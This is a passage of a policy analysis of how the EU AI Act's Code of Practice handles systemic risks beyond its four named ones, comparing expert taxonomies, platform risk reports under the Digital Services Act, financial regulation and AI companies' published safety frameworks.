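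Some indirect evidence suggests that the chairs tried to accommodate companies. The open letter quotes an explainer in which the chairs said they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. According to the letter, however, all but one of those frameworks failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. A Code built around those frameworks would naturally start with the risks companies already tested for.

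After the final text appeared, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators, told IAPP that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that providers had obtained "important concessions". Both claims fit the final text, which made rights risks a compulsory part of the search for systemic risks but kept the main list at four.

### How much the drafts can settle

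The drafting history is most useful against a signatory that treats the search for other risks as voluntary. If a company left concentration of power off its list without considering it, the AI Office could point out that the drafters added that example and removed the words "potential consideration".

Smaller changes between drafts are poor evidence of the duty's intended reach. The chairs warned in the second draft that they might not have got round to the parts they left unchanged. The drafters may have dropped the risk of dependence on a few models because they thought it was not systemic, or that "critical infrastructure" already covered it. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) describes each draft as "a work in progress" that reflects the views of the people consulted.

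It is also unclear whose intention should count. The chairs wrote the Code, but companies signed the final version, not the drafts or their notes. The chairs also sent mixed signals in July 2025, when they widened the search but asked the Commission to confine the duties to risks specific to the frontier. The negotiators can describe what they meant by Article 3(65), but they wrote their letter more than a year after agreeing the text, during a dispute about it.

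Most importantly, a voluntary code cannot change the legal definition of systemic risk. The AI Office said in a note to the December draft that this definition must mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign, and suggested that some of the criteria and lists might belong in its own guidelines. The drafters' intentions could hardly bind a company that refused to sign, so they cannot settle what "specific to" means for signatories either.

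The drafters did not expect companies' searches to find everything. The third draft recommended reviewing the Code every two years, with a faster procedure for emergency updates when large-scale, irreversible harm was imminent. The drafters had not worked out how that procedure would operate and asked readers for ideas.

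## Which other systemic risks experts name

The first draft of the Code had six risks on its main list. Eight days later, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) listed thirteen in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They had reviewed the academic literature to find out what scholars mean by a systemic risk from AI, and hoped regulators and companies would use the result.

### A review of 86 papers

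The team searched Web of Science and Scopus, which cover most academic fields, and MyHein, which covers law. They looked for documents that combined a term for AI with a phrase such as "systemic risk", "societal harm" or "existential risk". The search returned 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened all the titles and abstracts, then checked 112 documents closely and kept 86. Most of the 26 they rejected did not discuss risks.

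From the 86, Uuk and colleagues drew 13 categories and 50 sources of risk. The sources include races between developers, automation bias (people's tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it) and "algorithmic monoculture", in which so many people rely on one model that its faults become widespread. A signatory could use the list of sources at step (b) of Measure 2.1, which requires it to examine the sources of each candidate risk. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) also contains an extensive catalogue of risk sources, with measures for managing them.

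The taxonomy lists risks that scholars have written about, without any judgment of whether they are plausible. One of the 86 papers, for example, considers the danger of finding an alien AI during the search for extraterrestrial life. Many of the papers had not been peer reviewed, and Uuk and colleagues describe their reading as rapid and the taxonomy as a first version.

The taxonomy also fits the AI Act less closely than it seems to. The paper quotes the definition in Article 3(65) but interprets it as large-scale risks to society, leaving out the condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Some of the papers the taxonomy draws on date from 2014 and 2015, years before ChatGPT, and concern AI in general. The team took some of its search terms from the Act's definition and examples, so the overlap between the taxonomy and recital 110 is weak evidence that either lists the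 right risks.

According to Uuk and colleagues, systemic risks seldom have a single source and usually build up gradually, more like climate change than a sudden event. A signatory that gave much weight to two of the contributing characteristics, high velocity and asymmetric impact, would tend to reject the kind of harm considered typical in this literature.

### What 272 experts estimated

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries how much harm each of 24 AI risks was likely to cause between 2025 and 2030. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about,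 so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Under "business as usual", where nobody adds further safeguards specific to AI, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe within five years. These five had the highest average severity:

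| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Covered by a specified risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | Mostly |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | No |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | Mostly, but autonomous weapons are a gap |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | No |
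| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Mostly not: it concerns accidental falsehoods, while harmful manipulation is strategic |

The order means little, since only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. But the panel considered power centralisation about as severe as weapons and cyberattacks. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full set, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

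The percentages are much less reliable as forecasts. They are averages of personal beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, but they used a far higher threshold, 800 million deaths in one case.

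The scale also covered very different harms. An expert who expected $100 billion in losses from fraud and one who expected a worldwide dictatorship would both have put points in the top level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people can picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual social change, which may have lowered the scores for slow harms. Overreliance on AI, for instance, ranked eighth among the experts' chosen concerns but twentieth by severity.

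The panel made a second set of estimates, assuming that governments and organisations took pragmatic, cost-effective measures. The chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell from about 17% to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The last three are not among the four specified risks.

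Experts assigned high or primary responsibility for nearly all 24 risks to developers of general-purpose models, which supports asking those developers to look beyond the four named risks. However, Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards in a model cannot resolve structural problems such as concentrated power, which they consider matters for competition policy, labour protection and governance. This argument would be a poor reason for a provider to reject such risks at step (c), because that step concerns whether a systemic risk stems from the model, and whether the provider can fix it alone matters only later.

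### Jobs and human autonomy

Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code, also led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report covers two subjects under "systemic risks": effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. The Code names neither, whether as a specified risk or as an example in Appendix 1.1. The report puts loss of control under "malfunctions", so it uses "systemic" more narrowly than the AI Act does.

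The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says general-purpose AI is likely to automate a wide range of cognitive work, but that economists disagree about whether new jobs will replace those lost. According to a summary of the report on Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the evidence so far is mixed. Demand has fallen for work that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, and risen for complementary skills. Newer research has found no significant effect on overall employment, although junior software engineers and customer service agents may be worse off. On human autonomy, Computer Weekly highlights the concern that reliance on AI tools can weaken memory and critical thinking and encourage automation bias.

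Such publications could matter legally because the Act covers reasonably foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. A provider that left employment off its list of risks in 2026 would find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

In its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), the Dutch organisation ALLAI asked the drafters to add the displacement of workers and the loss of human agency to the list of systemic risks. It also proposed model homogeneity, large-scale unfair competition and the danger of providers becoming "too big to fail".

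### Where the candidates fall in the Code

The first thirteen rows below are the categories from Uuk and colleagues. The last five are narrower candidate risks from Saeri and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and ALLAI. Many of the matches are judgement calls, especially where a category is broad.

| Candidate | Place in the Code | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Specified risk | Loss of control |
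| Warfare | Specified risk | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks |
| Security | Specified risk, in part | Cyber offence covers cyber warfare, but arms races and geopolitical instability are absent |
| Information | Specified risk, in part | Harmful manipulation covers deliberate distortion; Appendix 1.1 adds false content |
| Democracy | Example in Appendix 1.1 | Democratic processes |
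| Discrimination | Example in Appendix 1.1 | Non-discrimination |
| Economy | Example in Appendix 1.1, in part | Economic security, with no mention of inequality or labour exploitation |
| Environment | Example in Appendix 1.1 | Environment |
| Fundamental rights | Example in Appendix 1.1, in part | Only some rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression |
| Harms to non-humans | Example in Appendix 1.1 | Non-human welfare |
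| Power | Example in Appendix 1.1 | Concentration of power |
| Governance | Absent from both | Failures of regulation and oversight |
| Irreversible change | Absent from both | Irreversibility is a contributing characteristic, not a named risk |
| Mass job loss | Absent from both by name | Could come under economic security |
| Loss of human autonomy | Absent from both by name | Could come under society as a whole |
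| Competitive dynamics | Absent from both | Races between developers or states |
| Model homogeneity | Absent from both by name | The December 2024 draft mentioned reliance on the same few models |
| Providers "too big to fail" | Absent from both by name | Could come under economic security |

Nine of the thirteen academic categories fall wholly or mostly outside the four specified risks. Hacker and colleagues observe that the descriptions of these four make almost no reference to fundamental rights, apart from a limited one under harmful manipulation. For most risks that academics call systemic, whether a signatory identifies them therefore depends on how it carries out its own search.

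### Three candidates under the legal test

The expert panel estimated how severe each risk was but was not asked whether the risk met the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), so a high score does not make a risk systemic in law. Mass job loss, environmental harm and harm to animals each fit poorly with a different essential characteristic of systemic risk.

**Mass job loss** would clearly have a significant impact on the Union market, and it could spread through the products that other firms build on a model. It is more doubtful that the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, because some of the clearest early effects are in writing and translation, which models well behind the frontier can also do. On the increase reading, the risk would still qualify if a frontier model could replace, say, a team of engineers that a cheaper model could only assist. To show this, the signatory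 would have to compare the effects of different models, so figures on employment in AI-exposed jobs would not be enough.

Specificity is easier to defend for **environmental harm**, because the damage comes partly from the electricity that computing uses, and the Act treats training compute as a proxy for capability. It is less clear that the harm spreads across the value chain. Training emissions occur before any other firm builds on the model, and those firms do not pass them on to their customers. Running the model produces more emissions with each use, including use through other firms' products, so a signatory could argue that this part of the harm does spread. A provider could reply that those products do not inherit the harm as they would a bias or a security flaw.

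**Harm to animals** may fail the legal test for systemic risk, which requires an impact on the Union market. Suppose a model helps farms keep more animals in worse conditions, and many farm software companies build on it. Meat prices might fall across the Union, but the lower price is not the harm. Article 3(65) also does not list animals among the interests it covers. Signatories still have to consider non-human welfare because the Code names it as an example.

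The Delphi study had a related difficulty with AI welfare, the concern that AI systems might themselves suffer. Its scale of harms did not cover such suffering, and the experts struggled to rate the risk. Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main charts and cautioned against taking its low scores to mean it was unimportant. They add that the study probably undercounts harm to animals as well.

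### Risks that nobody has described

*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Collingridge dilemma, in which people have the most influence over a technology early on, when they know the least about its consequences. This dilemma inevitably limits reviews of published work. The 2024 taxonomy could include a danger only if somebody had already described it in an academic document in English. The Delphi panel rated 24 categories fixed in advance, which an earlier project had drawn from 74 existing frameworks. Peter Slattery worked on that project, the Delphi study and the 2024 taxonomy, so agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than if separate teams had produced them.

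Broad categories can also hide new dangers. Saeri and colleagues admit that "weapons and cyberattacks" covers risks ranging from a state's autonomous weapons programme to one person misusing an ordinary AI tool. A team that listed only "economic security" might overlook the possibility that shopping agents from rival firms could learn to keep prices high.

A signatory could go further by imagining how people might use its model in a few years and asking specialists which of the resulting harms are credible. Fröhling and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, in which AI agents suggest a wide range of possibilities and human experts assess them. ALLAI wanted the Code to include an explicit method for forecasting risks, but the final text mentions forecasts only as one of several sources of information a signatory may use. A company can therefore take its whole list from published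 taxonomies, which would give it many candidate risks but no new ones.

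## How similar duties have worked for platforms and finance

Very large online platforms had an open-ended duty to look for systemic risks before AI developers did. The Digital Services Act requires them to assess four categories of risk but doesn't limit them to those four, so their reports show what big technology companies do when they are legally required to look beyond a list. This evidence is only observational, because every platform above the size threshold has the duty and nobody knows which risks the companies would have reported without it.

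### What the platforms listed

The platforms wrote their first reports in 2023 and published a first set in late November 2024. By then, some had completed a second assessment, according to *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD. The platforms published another set in November 2025. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), the body of national regulators, drew on published assessments from 23 platforms and two search engines for its latest annual report, including those from TikTok, Facebook, Booking.com and Wikipedia.

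Hardly any social media platforms went beyond the four legal categories. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, examined their first two rounds of reports and found one exception. Meta had added a category called "Deceptive and Misleading" for Facebook and Instagram, covering attempts to deceive or defraud users, usually for personal gain. The other additions subdivided the legal categories, for example by splitting illegal content into terrorist content, hate speech, child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement. Even Meta's category may not be new, because most fraud is already illegal, and Watolla accepts that the law's categories arguably cover it.

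This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Few harms fall outside the four broad categories, so a platform can find a new danger without needing a new category for it. Instagram's 2025 report, quoted by the European Board for Digital Services, lists "AI kissing apps" and nudification tools (which make people in photographs appear naked) among new trends that may affect sexual exploitation. Online marketplaces describe how generative AI helps people produce realistic fake reviews in large numbers. These are new ways of causing familiar harms, and it is unclear from the reports whether the companies found them through their own searches or learned of them from the news.

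In its report, quoted by Lawfare, Wikipedia rejected one candidate because it did not consider it an EU systemic risk or "clearly linked to Wikipedia's design/functioning/use". An AI developer might give much the same reasons for dropping a candidate at step (c) of Measure 2.1. Lawfare expects cautious legal departments to keep such material out of public reports unless the law requires it.

### How far they examined their own design

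Critics most often say that platforms write about what other people do on their services and little about how the services work. Liberties and EPD reviewed the 2025 reports of seven services: Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok, X and LinkedIn. They checked, among other things, whether each platform treated its own design as a source of risk to public debate and elections. On a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong", Meta's and Google's services scored "weak" and LinkedIn scored "limited". In their reports, the platforms mostly blamed "bad actors" and treated recommendation algorithms as neutral tools that these actors might misuse. Liberties and EPD saw no real progress since the previous round.

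Other reviews reached similar conclusions. What to Fix, which studies how platforms pay content creators, covered seven services in *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation*. It found that they had not adequately assessed the risks of their payment schemes, even though they had launched or retired several during the year. ECNL, a Dutch civil society organisation, looked at three rounds of assessments from 2023 to 2025 and concluded in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that they were unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.

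These reviewers are mostly campaigners, and each chose a subject on which it already wanted platforms to do more. The platforms give their side in their own reports. X wrote in 2024 that it operates in a "multi-platform risk environment", that many harms on its service extend from offline ones, and that bad actors "may stay a step ahead". Watolla objects that this moves responsibility from the company to its users. X is partly right about harassment, because the people who organise it often use several services at once, as Instagram also says in its report. But their use of other services does not explain why X's algorithm shows a particular abusive post to a million people. LinkedIn did consider whether its design could make harm worse, and concluded that its professional character reduced the risk.

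Platforms do sometimes mention the risks of their own design. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025), a brief by a research centre in Washington, credits YouTube with expressly considering how its features could contribute to behavioural addiction in children. TikTok's 2025 report lists extended use, repeated exposure to certain content and social comparison among possible effects on younger users, though it adds that these may depend on the "choices of the individual". But the reports usually lack evidence. YouTube, for example, describes its time limits without showing whether they work.

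### What the companies knew

Lawsuits in the United States have made it possible to check some of these reports against internal company documents. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared Meta's and TikTok's EU assessments with such documents, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk II* (2026) did the same for Snap and YouTube. Snap and YouTube had both discussed and studied the risks of features that keep people on a service, such as notifications, autoplay and game-like rewards. According to the institute, their public assessments contained comparatively little about these risks and concentrated on content and what users do. TikTok's internal teams believed that time-management tools would do little about harmful use by minors, but the company's EU assessment presented one of these tools without considering whether it worked.

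A duty to search is supposed to help companies notice dangers they would otherwise miss, but these companies had already noticed and studied the danger. The problem was what they were willing to report, so asking them to consult more widely or read more literature would not have solved it.

The documents are limited as evidence because lawyers suing a company choose the records that help their case, and one worried employee's email is not the company's considered view. The platforms might also have told the Commission more than they told the public, although Liberties and EPD understood in 2025 that the public reports were very close to the versions the Commission received.

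Independent auditors check the platforms' compliance every year, but the first audits, like the first assessments, mostly gave too little attention to design, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*. An auditor who checks that a company followed its own procedure may have no reason to ask about a risk that the procedure left out.

### When regulators compare the reports

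The Digital Services Act supplements platforms' self-assessments with outside evidence. The second annual overview by the European Board for Digital Services and the Commission, from July 2026, includes risks that no platform had identified if several independent experts had corroborated them. More than 30 organisations sent material for it. Save the Children Denmark, for instance, reported that people can create sexualised images of minors with AI tools that platforms now build into services children use. It called this a risk that "may currently be overlooked", and the overview mentions the risk.

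The corroboration requirement keeps out weak claims, but it also delays new ones, because a danger that only one research group has seen would not count until others confirmed it.

The overview states that it is neither guidance nor an assessment of compliance, so a platform that missed a risk described there is under no instruction to add it. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies "massive risks" on online platforms* reported that the Commission considered the platforms' risk management "generally effective", although the Board had expressly declined to judge compliance in its first edition too.

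Watolla criticises that first edition, from November 2025, for summarising what others had written and following the law's four categories in order. She also thinks it covers only harms that have already happened, but according to the sentence she cites, the chapter gives no overview of risks that have materialised. Her complaint about comparison is stronger, because Snapchat rates severity on three levels, Pinterest on four and TikTok on five, while Google uses no scale, and the Board did not try to reconcile these approaches. Hacker and colleagues cite research on a deeper version of this difficulty, the "convergence problem", in which lawyers, engineers and social scientists can each produce a defensible account of systemic risks that is incompatible with the others.

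Regulators can also act against a single company. On 28 May 2026, the Commission found that Temu, an online marketplace, had failed to diligently identify, analyse and assess the risks of illegal products on its platform. This was its first non-compliance decision under the Act's risk assessment rules, and the Commission treated the poor assessment as a breach in its own right. But illegal products fall under the first risk category named in the Act, and nobody yet knows what would happen to a platform that missed a risk the Act does not name.

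### How financial authorities add a new source of risk

In finance, regulators, who have no product to sell, decide whether something new threatens the system. In the United States, the law that created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators, requires it to look for threats to financial stability, including those that arise outside the financial sector. The council's *Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risk Identification, Assessment, and Response* (2023) explains how it does this. The framework lists eight vulnerabilities that commonly contribute to such threats and four channels through which they spread, though neither list is meant to be complete.

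Some commenters on the draft wanted fixed thresholds at which a vulnerability would become a threat. The council refused, because a figure that is informative in one sector may be irrelevant in another. Others complained that the lists were too broad or vague. The Code's contributing characteristics are open to the same complaint. A regulator can use the freedom that vague lists give it to pursue an unfamiliar risk, but a company may be tempted to use that freedom to shorten its list of risks.

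Artificial intelligence is a recent example of a new source of risk. On 4 December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published *AI and systemic risk* (2025), a report by its Advisory Scientific Committee. The committee began with the known sources of systemic risk in finance and asked how AI's properties could interact with them, as its members explain in World Commerce Review's *AI and systemic risk*. It then looked for market failures and for costs that firms impose on others, and considered what regulators could do about them. The report also covers reliance on a small number of suppliers, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU banks resilient but risks remain from instability, warns ESRB* (2025). This resembles the dependence on a few models that the Code's drafters included in December 2024 and later removed.

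A bank could hardly have done this work alone, because it cannot easily find out how many of its competitors depend on the same AI model.

The ESRB was not especially quick, though, as its report appeared three years after the release of ChatGPT and drew on existing work by economists and other official bodies. The committee made a known concern official and connected it to the tools of financial supervision. Because its method starts from known sources of risk, it can more easily miss harm that arises in an entirely new way. The report also did not create duties for banks. The ESRB's *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025) describes it as calling for a "measured" approach and possible adjustments to the rules that keep banks sound.

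### What carries over to AI developers

The platforms' habit of staying close to the risks listed in law is probably the pattern that best applies to AI developers. It would be more harmful under the Code, because an AI developer could keep to the four specified systemic risks without considering fundamental rights or mental well-being, both of which are covered by the platforms' four categories.

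The evidence from the lawsuits is harder to apply to AI developers. Platforms earn money from the time people spend on them, so they had a reason to play down the risks of features such as autoplay. A developer that sells a model mainly to other businesses has less reason to hide the risk that consumers will become dependent on the model, though it may be just as reluctant to report a risk that could delay a release.

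Confidentiality could make risk assessments better or worse. Almost everything known about the platforms' weak assessments comes from outsiders who read published reports or court records. Few outsiders will see a Model Report, so if a developer left out a risk that its own staff had studied, the omission might come to light only through a lawsuit or a former employee. But lawyers have less reason to cut material from a document that only a regulator will read, and such a document may also be less exposed to politics. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* found that several American companies had changed how they described risks from hate speech and misinformation in 2025, in line with political changes at home. The platforms' record doesn't show whether secrecy makes companies more candid, because they wrote their reports knowing that the public would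 read them.

Experience in finance supports giving one authority the task of looking across firms, but it is weaker evidence of how well the AI Office would do it. The office receives reports from only a few developers, which makes comparison easier than it is for the platforms' regulators. It could notice, for instance, that two companies had identified a risk that a third had not. But bank supervisors have standard figures on how institutions depend on one another, while the AI Office could not learn from Model Reports how many hospitals or payment firms use the same model.

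In one respect, the AI Office has more influence over the search for risks than the European Board for Digital Services does. Platforms may treat the Board's annual overview as background reading, but signatories could not treat a similar overview from the AI Office that way.

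## What providers' published documents identify

AI developers' public documents mostly keep to the Code's four specified risks, much as social media companies mostly kept to the risks that the Digital Services Act names. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and xAI have all signed at least the Code's Safety and Security Chapter. None of them appears to have publicly declared a systemic risk clearly outside those four. But their full Model Reports are confidential, so any of these companies may have identified one and told only the AI Office.

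### What the companies have published

Much of the public material exists because California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The Code requires public summaries only where they are necessary. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, serves as both its Californian framework and its public summary for the Code. Because SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks, it gives companies little reason to write about slower harms, so these documents may understate what the companies do under the Code.

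Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1 of a document that first appeared in May 2024. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's, developed from voluntary commitments that sixteen developers made in May 2024. xAI's current framework (2026) took effect on 30 June.

Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* dates from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, before the drafters had finished the Code. It focuses on three domains, including weapons and cyberattacks. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a set of answers for an OECD reporting scheme, Amazon says it uses the safety framework to define and classify the risks of its Nova models.

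Mistral does not seem to have published a comparable framework, and the Code does not automatically require it to. Mistral does publish model cards, which are short documents about a model's abilities and limits. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card* (2026), an outside record of one card, Mistral discloses that the model resists attempts to override its system prompt, the standing instructions a business customer gives it. This is useful to the customer but has little to do with identifying systemic risks.

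| Company | Search for further risks | Risks named beyond the four | Reasons for rejecting candidates | Acceptance criteria and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A "holistic" process and its sources of information | None | None | Tiers for three of the four; a general rule for the risk left after safeguards |
| Anthropic | Studies other domains and tests for emergent capabilities | None as systemic | None in its overview | Tiers for the specified risks; a usage policy for many other harms |
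| Google | Considers a wide range of risks and keeps looking for new domains | None | General: severe harm is likeliest in the chosen domains | Capability levels in the chosen domains |
| Microsoft | Several methods, including open-ended testing | Advanced autonomy, which overlaps with loss of control | General: no threat to national security or to public safety at scale | Four risk levels for each tracked capability; a broader programme for the rest |
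| Amazon | A promise to update the framework | None apparent | None apparent | No public release above a threshold without appropriate safeguards |
| Mistral AI | No public framework apparent | None apparent | None apparent | None apparent for systemic risks |
| xAI | The steps of Measure 2.1, in brief | None | None | Criteria for every identified risk, without details |

Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" category covers a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. It is hardly new, because the Code's drafters had already merged automated AI research into loss of control, one of the four named risks.

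xAI comes closest to the wording of Measure 2.1. It undertakes to compile a taxonomy of risks, analyse their characteristics, identify the systemic ones and develop scenarios for each. In its previous framework, from December, xAI (2025) had covered two categories, malicious use and loss of control. The June version has the Code's four. xAI attributes them to "early analysis", but a footnote explains that this analysis followed the Code.

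xAI also reverses the Code's order, in which the search for risks starts from interests such as public health and fundamental rights. xAI mentions these interests only as things the four risks might damage, so its team could easily miss a harm to fundamental rights that involves no weapon, hacking, manipulation or loss of control.

Some of xAI's text matches that of other companies. Google and xAI both commit to keep assessing whether there are "other risk domains where significant or severe risks may arise". Two of xAI's sentences on residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, are the same as OpenAI's. One of them refers to risk tiers for each category, although xAI sets out no tiers. Shared sentences are poor evidence that a company has designed its own search for other risks, though sharing good text is sensible, and METR wrote its sample framework for that purpose.

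### OpenAI's framework in detail

OpenAI uses "systemic" for both catastrophic risks under Californian law and systemic risks under the AI Act. Its definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from its most advanced models. The only example it gives is a model that materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident.

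OpenAI introduces the example with the word "including", so it is not a limit, but it still suggests what kind of harm the company has in mind. A diffuse harm has no single incident, and even the €168 million loss from the shared flaw in the hypothetical Brenta case would fall far short of the figure.

To identify systemic risks, OpenAI draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments, including the European Commission. "Based on this analysis", it arrives at the same four categories that the Code names. OpenAI's descriptions of weapons and cyber offence also follow the Code's Appendix 1.4 closely. An independent analysis would be unlikely to produce exactly this list, so OpenAI probably took it from the Code.

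OpenAI does not mention a list of candidate risks, the five types of harm in Appendix 1.1 or the nine characteristics, and it names no risk that it considered and dropped. METR's sample framework is more specific, referring to economic security and non-human welfare.

In the document, OpenAI treats harmful manipulation differently from the other three risks. For each of those three, it estimates probability and severity and publishes three tiers of capability. At the lowest cyber tier, a model may help with known methods of attack. At the highest, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI has published no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before release.

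The argument is reasonable, since an influence campaign can consist of thousands of posts that each look harmless. But the Code allows criteria other than tiers only for risks beyond the four it names. Its recitals leave room for alternative means that demonstrably achieve equal or better safety, though OpenAI does not demonstrate this in the summary.

Google is a little further along, with one "exploratory" capability level for manipulation. xAI lists manipulation among its four risks but discusses only the other three separately. Manipulation is a societal risk that companies must assess, and they have made little progress on it. They have therefore probably made even less on the concentration of power, which they are allowed to reject.

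OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk is unacceptable. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. This policy is cautious, but it requires a threshold. OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", so it could adopt some other limit for a fifth risk, but it does not propose one.

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was more explicit about new dangers. It made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of five key elements and committed OpenAI to a continual process for finding categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026), a statement on the AI Act from 31 July, has no such element. It still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of OpenAI's approach, so the process may continue there, but it does not present the process as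 part of the company's work under the Code. Its example of governance adapting in practice is cybersecurity.

OpenAI plans to reassess the framework at least once every 12 months and to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days of an update. If it added a fifth category, the public would therefore learn of it within that time.

### Reasons for leaving a risk out

No company seems to publish a list of the candidate risks it has rejected. Microsoft comes closest to giving reasons. Its rule is to track capabilities that could threaten national security or pose "at-scale public safety risks", and to leave other risks to its broader AI governance programme. It says many of those other risks, such as bias and discrimination, are shaped by how people use a model and by laws and norms that vary between regions.

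Whether a recruitment tool treats applicants unfairly does depend partly on the employer and how it uses the results. But some of the bias may lie in the model itself. Microsoft's rule is also narrower than Article 3(65), which is not limited to national security and public safety. Microsoft may well apply the full legal test in its Model Reports, but a team that followed only the published rule would drop most of the examples in Appendix 1.1 before it reached that test.

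Microsoft also uses general tests of six abilities, including scientific reasoning and software engineering, to decide which models need a closer look. It chooses difficult tests, on which the best models typically score below 70%, and avoids ones tied to an application, such as predicting financial markets. This is an efficient way to find a model that might help somebody build a weapon, but it would not identify a model that was dangerous because so many people relied on it.

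Google's rule for accepting risk has a similar gap. Google tests models against "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that arise at lower capability. If a model reaches none of these levels, Google deems its risk acceptable, because the model should lack the capabilities that a significant or severe scenario requires. That reasoning holds only if the levels cover every such scenario. Under this rule, a further systemic risk without its own level could not stop a release, however serious, unless Google first updated its approach.

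Google DeepMind (2025) announced more detail on "systematic risk identification" when version 3.0 of the framework came out in September 2025. The current version covers risk identification in one paragraph.

Google gives a rare public example of a company weighing one of the contributing characteristics. It counts the "lower velocity" of harm from manipulation as a reason against costly protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Google still treats manipulation as a potentially severe risk, so the speed of harm affects only the choice of safeguards.

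### Risks that a company only monitors

Companies study many more harms than they classify as systemic risks. In the July 2026 update of its overview of voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists work on discrimination, child safety, election integrity and the emotional effects of AI. It has also published six editions of an Economic Index, which uses millions of anonymised conversations to track how people use its Claude models in their work. But as Anthropic describes it, the compliance framework covers only weapons, cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

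If Anthropic declared mass job loss a systemic risk, it would have to carry out the Code's full assessment and hold back any model whose risk was unacceptable. Publishing the Economic Index does not oblige it to do either. The index may still be more useful to outsiders than a confidential report, because Anthropic releases the data for other researchers to use.

Monitoring can still lead to identification, because a signatory must consider what it learns about its own models when it lists candidate risks. A company whose researchers had measured emotional dependence among its users would struggle to explain leaving that risk off the list.

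A company can also measure the source of a further risk but treat that source as part of one of the four named risks. xAI tests its models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, because it might make loss of control worse. The same measurements would be relevant to emotional dependence, which xAI does not mention.

### Methods for finding unknown risks

Red teaming means probing or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Most red teaming has a specific target, such as getting a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. In open-ended red teaming, testers explore the model without a fixed list of dangers, so they may find behaviour that nobody had thought to test for.

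Microsoft reports studying potential new risks through open-ended red teaming, literature reviews, incident monitoring, outside experts and horizon scanning (watching systematically for early signs of change). Anthropic's testers look for emergent capabilities, but its overview does not make clear how much of their work is open-ended. OpenAI, by contrast, mentions red teaming by human experts mainly as a check on whether a model has reached a threshold.

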